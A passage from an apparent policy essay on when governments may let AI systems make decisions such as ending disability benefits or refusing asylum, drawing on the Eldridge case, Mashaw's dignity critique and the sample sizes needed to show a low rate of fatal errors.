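| End of disability benefits | May be the person's whole income | Payments continue until a human hears the appeal | A larger trial, with separate tests for unusual conditions |
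| Refusal of asylum | Possibly death | Human decision before removal | Silent runs only, unless very strong evidence appears |

People can apply the same factors and still disagree about the facts. In Eldridge's case, the two sides' figures for how often reviewers reversed the agency's decisions ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those appealed at a certain stage. A ministry should therefore say which decisions it will count before it starts a trial of an AI system. Later repayment may also be worth less than it seems. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

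Soon after the decision, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the test is mainly about accuracy and cost, and neglects people's dignity and their interest in taking part. The same objection applies here, so the test can't replace the separate argument about what people are owed besides a correct result.

For the most serious decisions, the evidence may never be good enough. Suppose a government would accept at most one fatal mistake in every 1,000 asylum decisions. If experts check 3,000 of the system's decisions and find no fatal mistakes, the government can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below this limit. If they find one, they need to check about 4,700 in total for the same confidence. But the experts would have to recognise a fatal mistake from the file, and few governments find out what happens to the people they send back. If the proposer can't produce the evidence,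 the judge keeps the decision, because the burden of proof is on the proposer.
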